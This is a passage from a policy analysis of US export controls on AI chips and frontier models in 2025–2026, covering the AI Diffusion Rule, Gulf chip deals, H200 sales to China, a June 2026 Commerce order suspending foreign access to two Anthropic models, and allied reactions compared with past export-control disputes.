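The control also covered models made by foreigners. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes a new version of the foreign direct product rule for model weights. If a company in Abu Dhabi trained a large closed model on American chips, the US government could claim authority over the model even if no American had worked on it. The control applied to copies of the weights but not to hosted access, so a Polish bank could still use an American model over the internet.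 The June 2026 order on two of Anthropic's models put such access in doubt.

### The line through the single market

Ten of the 27 EU countries were among the 18 allies. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal, Austria, Greece and the three Baltic states, had caps. A German company could have bought unlimited chips for a data centre in Berlin, but it would have needed a licence to put them in Poznań. A Polish company could not have avoided the restrictions by building in Berlin, because its headquarters would still have been in Poland.

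Under the AI Diffusion Rule, trucking a rack of Nvidia servers from Germany to Poland would have been a re-export that needed US permission. But goods normally cross that border without customs checks, and EU law gave the German government no obvious reason to stop the truck.

Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day of the announcement. They said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers also protested and promised to press Washington for better treatment. Switzerland has leading universities and a national supercomputing centre but was also outside the 18, and it raised its exclusion with American officials.

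The caps would probably not have stopped any European project at first. The EU had just chosen its first seven "AI factories", publicly funded computing centres for researchers and companies. Two of them were in capped countries, Greece and Luxembourg, and each would use far fewer than 50,000 chips. The caps were more likely to do harm later, when an investor choosing between Warsaw and Frankfurt would have had to consider whether Poland might reach its cap. The Polish government also had to explain why the United States trusted it with F-35 fighter jets but not with unlimited Nvidia chips.

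### The drafters' reasons and the industry's

Biden's officials had two main reasons for the rule, one of which was smuggling. Chips for China already needed a licence, but chips for Singapore or Malaysia usually did not, so a Chinese buyer could set up a company in either country and send the chips on. The Center for a New American Security later estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. A national cap limits how many chips can reach China through one country even if nobody catches the smugglers.

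The drafters also wanted to keep the most powerful models in places they trusted. BIS warned that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. The White House said universal status would let companies expand abroad while "keeping frontier training at home". On this reasoning, a huge data centre in a capped country could be a problem even if no chips were smuggled, because someone might train a dangerous model there or store its weights under weak security.

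The second reason explains the caps better than the first, but neither explains why Portugal had one and Spain did not. BIS said it had favoured countries with good safeguards against diversion and strong technology industries. The EU has a common law on exports of dual-use goods, but each member state enforces it. The Portuguese authorities may well have been less experienced than the Spanish ones, but capping all of Portugal's AI chip imports was a blunt way to deal with that.

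Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* reports that Nvidia called the rule a threat to innovation and cross-border cooperation. Ken Glueck, an executive at the software company Oracle, wrote that it would give China most of the world market. Microsoft had less to lose because it could expect universal status, but its president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in capped countries such as Poland and Switzerland would worry about their future supply and turn to China.

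These companies all wanted to sell more chips or computing. Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, could not make enough AI chips even for China at the time, so it was hardly ready to supply the capped countries. Smith's point about confidence is harder to dismiss, because a data centre takes years to plan and its owner needs to know it will be able to buy the next generation of chips.

### Rescission and the Gulf deals

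On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a much simpler replacement. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, at the start of a tour of the Gulf.

Washington still wanted to control what foreign companies did with chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS used the same announcement to warn that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export controls. BIS suspected that the chips had been made with American technology without a licence. A French company could therefore risk American penalties for using them in France. BIS at first said the warning applied anywhere in the world, then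 removed those words.

The administration replaced caps with negotiated deals for the Gulf states. During Trump's tour it reached a preliminary agreement that could let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, in return for a promise to invest in American data centres. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. A full shipment to either company would have exceeded the ordinary cap for a whole country under Biden's rule.

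The bargains suited wealthy buyers, while smaller allies with little to invest in the United States had less to offer. They also gave Washington more control over individual projects than a general rule would, and more opportunity to make demands unrelated to security.

The administration also began promoting exports directly. In the White House's July 2025 executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, Trump said he wanted "American AI technologies, standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. The order led in October to the American AI Exports Program, which Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes. Under the program, groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data-centre equipment, data systems, models, security and applications. The government helps the groups it chooses with diplomacy and financing.

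The Commerce Department took proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and aimed to decide on each complete proposal within 60 days of receiving it, according to the Federal Register (2026). Selection does not exempt a package from export controls. The programme offers allied governments American systems to buy, but gives them no say in the American rules on who else may have those systems.

### The gap and the withdrawn draft

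BIS had announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally do so for 18 months. Since November 2023 BIS had required a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed that requirement into its own worldwide one. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left it formally in place, some sellers thought that the older requirement had lapsed too, and that they could supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence.

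On 31 May 2026, BIS said the license requirement had applied all along (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A supply-chain source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap by then, according to Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, but a single anonymous estimate is weak evidence for the number. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter.

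The administration had meanwhile tried to write a replacement for the Diffusion Rule. In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that officials had drafted a rule requiring American permission for nearly every export of AI chips. 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change* describes three tiers, based on the number of chips like the GB300 in an order. Orders of up to 1,000 chips would get a simple review. For orders of between 1,000 and 200,000, the buyer would need advance approval as well as a licence. For larger orders, the host country's government would have to negotiate with Washington and invest in American AI infrastructure.

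The draft applied the same steps to Britain and Japan as to everyone else, although Biden's rule had let their companies buy freely. It also made the Gulf bargain a general condition. The Commerce Department denied that it was bringing back the Diffusion Rule, but said it was discussing how to formalise the approach behind its "historic Middle East agreements", according to 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

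The US government withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it to other agencies, and gave no reason. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) suggested that officials may have found the draft too burdensome. Requiring investment in the US is also hard to defend as a security measure, because building a data centre there does not make a company's British data centre any safer.

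### Chips for China

While the US government was deciding how many chips its allies could buy, it was also deciding to allow more sales to China. The Biden administration had banned sales of the best AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the ban in 2023. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fall within the limits. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July and arranged in August to take 15 per cent of the revenue.

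On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's processing performance, with 25 per cent going to the US government. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS now considers licence applications case by case for chips with a processing performance score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's rival MI325X falls just within these limits, but the B200 exceeds them. The seller must certify that American customers have enough supply and that the Chinese buyer has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

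The testing requirement also helps the government collect its money. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan and have to enter the United States for testing before they go to China, so the government can tax them as imports. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes the 25 per cent tariff that Trump imposed on such chips when they are meant for customers outside the country.

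The easier terms apply only to exports from the United States. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), BIS still presumes it will deny licences to send the same chips to China from any other country. BIS would review an application from Nvidia to ship an H200 from California to Shanghai case by case, but would probably refuse a Dutch distributor's application to send the same chip from Rotterdam.

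Nvidia's sales to China give allies an obvious reply when Washington asks them to give up Chinese business. A Japanese minister pressed to stop Tokyo Electron from maintaining old machines can point out that Nvidia is selling China chips that SMIC would struggle to make with those machines. Washington can answer that a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can produce new chips for decades, so a government could sell chips but not the machines without contradicting itself. The administration also argues that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on them.

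Both arguments have some force, but the 25 per cent payment to the US Treasury weakens them. Washington cannot easily tell ASML that a sale to China is too dangerous at any price when it has set a price for American sales. It also made this trade-off between security and revenue alone, then asked the allies to accept a stricter version for their companies.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Status | Reach among allies |
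|---|---|---|
| National chip caps | Rescinded in November 2026; never enforced | None |
| Control on closed model weights | Rescinded in November 2026; never enforced | None |
| Chip licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand | In force | Those countries, and allied companies operating there |
| Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | In force | Every country |
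| Case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China | In force | Exports from the United States only |
| Worldwide licensing with investment conditions | Draft, withdrawn in March 2026 | Would have covered all allies |
| AI chip provisions in the annual defence bill | Before Congress | Aimed at sales to China |

The November 2026 rule ended the legal split within the EU. Poland and Germany are again subject to the same rules, and an ordinary buyer in either can import AI chips without an American licence. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates still need licences because the rule restored the older requirements for their country group, according to Morrison Foerster.

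The data-centre control applies to all of them. Before November, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia chips could rent them abroad, because BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position and says the new rule narrows it but does not quite abandon it. The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. A Spanish data centre that was already renting more than this to a Chinese AI developer has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Computing for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media is exempt.

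The five countries face new licence requirements because BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to them will be diverted to China. Two of them, Thailand and Brazil, are major non-NATO allies of the United States. Singapore had joined Pax Silica, Washington's coalition on AI supply chains. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

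American companies do not need these licences if the seller reports the shipment. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without one, while a Japanese or French competitor has to apply even if it has a clean record. BIS may trust American companies more because it can punish them more easily. But the exemption also helps American cloud companies win customers in one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets.

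Singapore responded cautiously. Two ministries said they were studying the details (AsiaOne, *US chip export control*, 2026). The government defended the country as a trusted business hub and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). It did not threaten to block the rule or retaliate. BIS released the rule as Trump set off to meet Xi (The Straits Times, *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026), so Singapore also had reason to wait and see whether the rule would remain in place after the trip.

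In July 2025, while Washington was considering restrictions on Malaysia, the Malaysian government introduced its own control, requiring permits to send American AI chips out of the country. BIS put Malaysia on the list anyway. The Netherlands had done better with its lithography licences, but Malaysia's permits were a weaker control because they didn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips that stayed in the country.

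## The June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic not to let any foreigner use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic had no way to tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Users in allied countries had no warning, and their governments failed to get an exemption. Since then the White House has played a larger role in deciding who may use the most powerful American models.

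The chip controls limit what allies can buy and keep. This order stopped them from using something that had never left Anthropic's control.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed some questions, such as those about cybersecurity, to an older and weaker model. Anthropic said at the launch that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected members of Project Glasswing, which has some foreign members and gives cyber defenders and infrastructure companies early access to Anthropic's strongest models.

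The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models for dangers, both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that a person close to the company had told Reuters the US government approved the release. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for reviewing new models, but officials had until August to work out the details.

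### Eighteen days in June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, so it took effect at once. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking the order. US export law does not count permanent residents as foreign, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to provide Fable 5 to a German engineer on a work visa but not to one with a green card.

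Officials worried that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and that other public models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws.

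The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that from Anthropic's point of view, the order looked like an overreaction at best and revenge at worst. But two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The government was therefore probably worried about more than one company, although OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a legal order.

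More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. By 24 June, parts of the National Security Agency had also lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). An Indian engineer at an American power company on the list could now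 use Mythos 5, but a British power company could not. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the restrictions on Fable 5.

The department lifted those too on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. Neither letter had set out terms for a full release, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists what the company had promised the US government:

- earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the government's testers
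- prompt notice of serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- computing power and dedicated teams for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic did not call these promises conditions, and some of them continued work it was already doing. But when Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, he cited the company's commitment to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases", so the promises were probably part of what the government required. Anthropic also trained a new filter against the reported bypass. SC Media UK reported that the company had started to verify users' nationality as well, but Anthropic did not mention this in its account, and it would have had little reason to do so once foreigners could use Fable 5 again.

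Anthropic made all of these promises to the US government. Allied governments gained no right to test future models or to be told about future bypasses, and on 30 June Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

### Is using a model the same as importing it?

Bloomberg published the first letter on 16 June, allowing outside lawyers to check its legal basis. Lutnick had cited two provisions. One, a section of the 2018 export control act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control specialist told Reuters that the department had never used it before. The other, a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

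The military intelligence rule is an odd basis for an order that also covered civilians in allied countries. The department could argue that a Chinese agency can open an account through a friendly country, which is also the usual argument for controlling re-exports. But Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require licences for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose.

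Legally, the order also had to cover an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote before the letter became public that the government's authority was plausible but uncertain. He distinguished three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and any use of it.

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law. If Anthropic gave a copy to a foreign engineer, it would almost certainly be releasing technology. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives the weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the people the company might need to fix the safeguards.

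Hosted access is much harder to call an export. BIS had excluded remote use in its advisory opinions since 2009 if the user received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests members thought BIS lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 rule, technology has to be revealed to count as released, and potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's replies, and the essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat those as a release of the model.

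The essay expects the department to respond by citing distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce part of a model, selling answers starts to look like selling the technology. But a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, and the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The distillation argument is also much stronger against an account that sends millions of questions than against a person who sends ten.

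Alternatively, the department could treat individual answers as exports. The regulations define technology partly as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyberweapon might qualify. Because the user receives the answer, a release would clearly have taken place. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models by name and did not mention particular answers or identify the controlled items they might help produce. This theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would be hard to apply to a translation or a recipe.

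Another possible defence for Anthropic was the exception for published software, which exempts software from the export regulations if it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. According to the Harvard essay, this defence is plausible for the two models. It looks weak for Mythos 5, which was never public. Nearly anybody could use Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could copy it. The defence also conflicts with the company's better argument, because if letting people use Fable 5 does not release the model, it is hard to see how it publishes it.

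Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services for Russia under an emergency powers statute, but that statute bars it from controlling "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

The only known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion, a start-up that makes AI software for lawyers. Its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the court to block. Reagan likewise ended the pipeline sanctions in 1982 before an American court could rule on them. The legal doubts have not made BIS more cautious about controlling remote use, since its November 2026 rule on data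 centres also covers some of it.

### Evian

The order dominated the discussion of AI when G7 leaders met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. On his way there, Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission warned that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, repeated the argument she had made against the 2025 chip caps, that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*).

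British prime minister Keir Starmer asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). A source quoted in City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* gave Britain "zero chance" of an exemption, and officials indicated that they would probably relax the rules for everyone or not at all. These sources were anonymous, but no G7 government got an exemption, and Fable 5 did return to all countries at once.

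A British exemption hardly seems illogical, since Britain's institute had helped test the safeguards that the order was about. Ten days after the official's remark, Washington exempted foreigners who worked for approved American organisations, so it accepted that some foreigners could safely use even the less restricted model. It apparently trusted them when an American employer was responsible for them, but not when an allied government was.

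President Macron of France said it was good that American officials saw the dangers of frontier models, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, as Newsday (2026) reported. He agreed that democracies should keep advanced AI from authoritarian governments, but argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was milder and praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset".

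G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give selected countries or companies access to advanced American models. Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron hoped for progress within weeks. But the joint statement mostly gave officials more to study, including how frontier AI might affect financial stability and jobs. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, attended the leaders' lunch with other AI executives and said afterwards that "the consensus was we need something".

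In 1982, the French government could requisition Dresser France's work because the compressors were in France. The allies had no similar power over Fable 5, and a blocking statute could not have made an American company in San Francisco defy its own government. They could only ask for access or try to build a substitute.

### What defenders and testers lost

For the first two weeks almost nobody had the models, so American and allied cyber defenders were in much the same position. Approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 from 26 June, while Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait.

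Suppose a bank in New York and a bank in Frankfurt use the same payment software. If the New York bank uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in it and the supplier repairs the flaw, both banks are safer. But the Frankfurt bank cannot use Mythos 5 to check the programs it wrote itself until it is allowed access, and by then attackers may have a comparable model. A delay of a few weeks is a modest risk, but the risk grows with each new model if allied defenders always get access after American ones.

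The order also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission had to raise the matter with the White House because Anthropic could no longer decide it alone.

The June order made no exception for outside safety testing. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside testers need more access as models become more sophisticated, because they help developers find bypasses and other weaknesses. A British tester who found a new way round Fable 5's safeguards on the morning of 12 June could not have checked it on the model the next day.

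### Who has chosen the recipients since July

Anthropic and OpenAI used to decide who got early access to their strongest models. By mid-July the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations got it, two people told CNBC (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now required government approval. A White House official denied that it approved private companies' releases, and the administration described participation as voluntary. Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because companies may be free to refuse but know from the June order that the Commerce Department can cut off foreign access to their models.

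Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that when NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, the allies mostly argued over access outside the formal sessions. In early August the White House showed AI companies the review framework that Trump's June executive order had called for. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government would have 30 days to review a model before its release. During that time the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

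The administration decided not to publish the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify. An ally that wanted to become a trusted partner therefore could not look up the requirements, as a country seeking an exemption from the 2024 rules on chipmaking tools could. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had warned in July that giving access to only some countries would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between them and the rest.

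Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that comparable American bodies had received the model for testing beforehand but Britain's institute had not, the first time it had been left out of testing a major model. Anthropic did not explain why. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so this might have been a single decision rather than a policy.

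It began to look more like a policy on 25 September, when Reuters relayed a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The report does not prove that Washington was behind the decision on Mythos 5.1, but the institute's position would have been the same either way.

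The EU, meanwhile, was slowly gaining access to US models. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic released it to its first partners. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the negotiations took five months and that the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra. By then, Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's newest model.

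| Allied users | Last reported position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5 available again from 1 July |
| Glasswing's foreign partners | Still waiting for Mythos 5 on 30 June |
| ENISA | Testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, without Mythos 5.1 |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Tested GPT-6 Astra before release; did not get Mythos 5.1 before release; White House request in September to put US review first |

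Washington has a reasonable argument for getting access first, since a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and a government will naturally want to protect its own networks. But the British institute was testing the models for dangers that also concern Americans. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said the institute had more overall capacity than its American counterpart and called its exclusion from Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent". If he is right about the capacity, making the British testers wait also deprives Washington of useful warnings.

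European politicians mainly responded by calling for independence. Figures as far apart as Gabriel Attal, a centrist candidate for the French presidency, and Geert Wilders, the Dutch far-right leader, called for more European control over AI, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Macron promised more money for French AI. The order also added urgency to laws the Commission had already proposed to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. A paper from the University of Surrey advised Britain to seek guarantees of access from governments rather than rely on commercial contracts.

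### Was it worth acting so fast?

The best argument for acting alone and quickly is that no government can recall a dangerous capability once it has spread. Hoefer (2026) makes this case in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, although he is uneasy about the precedent. A government that waits for proof may act too late. Consulting the allies first would have taken time, and telling more people about an unrepaired bypass would have been risky.

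This argument supports a short pause on a hosted model better than a long control. Anthropic can switch its models off at any time, but nobody can recall published weights or a chip that has reached Shanghai. Lasting damage comes from what users do while the model is on, such as breaking into a network or collecting answers for distillation. If officials honestly believed that this was happening or about to happen, a pause of a few days was a precaution with little downside, and access was easy to restore afterwards.

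The scope Lutnick gave the order is harder to defend. A bypass works equally well for an American user, so nationality was a poor test of who was dangerous. The reported bypass also concerned Fable 5's safeguards, so it did not explain why vetted foreign partners should lose Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards. A fear that foreign spies would obtain Mythos 5 would explain it better. Hoefer mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but the report rested on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

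Foreign availability was also in dispute. If Anthropic was right that a Chinese model could find the same flaws, the order denied China very little. Hoefer contrasts two tests a government might use. It could restrict a model only if it adds substantially to what an adversary can already do, or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if adversaries can get that capability elsewhere. The first test would rarely affect allies, while the second is easier to apply but could cover almost every new frontier model. Lutnick did not say in his letter which test he was using, so allied governments could not predict when he might restrict another model.

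The choice of law probably caused part of the diplomatic damage. The administration had no statute designed for stopping an unsafe model, and export law was quick to use, but it treats foreigners differently from Americans. Suspending Fable 5 for everybody would have had the same practical effect for the first two weeks without treating the British and the French as the risk. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to set standards and a process for such decisions. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, complained that the government had "no graduated options" between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would require frontier AI companies to be able to slow down their most powerful models as well as shut them off.

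The order's lasting damage is hard to measure. Macron's warning that customers would leave is plausible, but Europe had no equally capable model to switch to, and ENISA spent the summer trying to get access to Mythos 5. Any loss of business would appear slowly, as governments and companies choose suppliers for systems they expect to use for ten years. They now have to consider that an American model could suddenly stop working.

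## When allies converge: the cases compared

American pressure has often changed what allied companies do, but it has less often led allied governments to write and enforce matching controls. Companies mostly obeyed when losing access to American parts, customers or dollars would have cost them more than giving up the forbidden sale. Governments mostly joined when they already accepted that the item itself was dangerous in the target's hands.

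### Ten cases side by side

The ratings below are rough judgements. Foreign availability counts every supplier outside the control, including allied companies whose governments refused to join.

| Case | Shared view of the threat | Foreign availability | US leverage | Who bore most of the cost | US consistency | Consultation | Legal form | Outcome at once | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
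| CoCom, 1949–50 | High | Low | High | All members | Mixed | High | Informal agreement, national laws | Common lists | Shorter lists in force |
| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | Low | High | Medium | European manufacturers | Low | Some, then an order | US order to foreign firms | Defiance | Gas flowing |
| Toshiba, 1987 | High | Medium | High | The two offenders | Low | Medium | Allies' own laws, then US import bans | Punishment, stricter laws | Stricter laws in force |
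| Encryption, 1996–98 | Mixed | High | Low | US software companies | Low | High | Loose guidelines, Wassenaar list | Partial agreement | Main limit gone |
| Cuba and Iran laws, 1996 | Low | High | Medium | European investors | Low | Low | US penalties on foreign firms | Blocking statute | Waivers continuing |
| Satellites, 1999 | Low | Medium | Medium | US suppliers, allied buyers | High | Low | US control on parts abroad | Licence delays | "ITAR-free" satellites on sale |
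| Iran, 2018 | Low | Medium | High | European companies | Low | Low | Secondary sanctions | Firms left, governments objected | European payment channel closed |
| Chipmaking tools, 2023 | Medium | Low | High | US firms, then allied ones | Mixed | High | Allies' own licensing | Matching rules with gaps | Due in 2028 |
| AI chip caps, 2025 | Mixed | Low | High | Nobody, as never enforced | Low | Low | US licences | Protests, then rescission | Due in 2030 |
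| Anthropic order, 2026 | Mixed | Disputed | High | Users everywhere | Low | None | Letter to one US company | Allies lost access | Due in 2031 |

Allied governments adopted substantial controls under their own laws in three of these cases: CoCom, Toshiba and the 2023 chip deal. In all three, they at least partly shared Washington's view of the danger, and Washington had a lot of leverage over them. But Washington had just as much leverage over allies in the 2018 Iran case and both AI cases, and they did not converge.

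All three successes relied on allied law, which makes legal form look like a perfect predictor of convergence. The link is partly circular, because convergence means that allies act under their own laws. A fairer test is whether Washington offered them that route in advance. It did in the 2024 rules on chipmaking tools, which exempted countries with comparable controls. The MATCH Act offers it too, but the Dutch government still objects.

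### Getting other governments to join

In *Coercive Cooperation*, the political scientist Lisa Martin (1992) studied why countries join sanctions that another country wants. She tested her ideas on 99 cases since 1945, then on four in detail. The four include the Siberian pipeline and the high-technology controls on the Soviet Union, according to Diebold's review.

Usually one country takes the lead, and the others are tempted to leave the restrictions to it and keep trading. The leader can threaten them or offer them something in return, but they have to believe it will follow through. Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, argued that a leader is more believable when backing down would hurt it politically. It can increase that political harm by choosing measures that hurt its own economy or by committing itself through an international institution. In Martin's data, costly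 measures went with high levels of cooperation.

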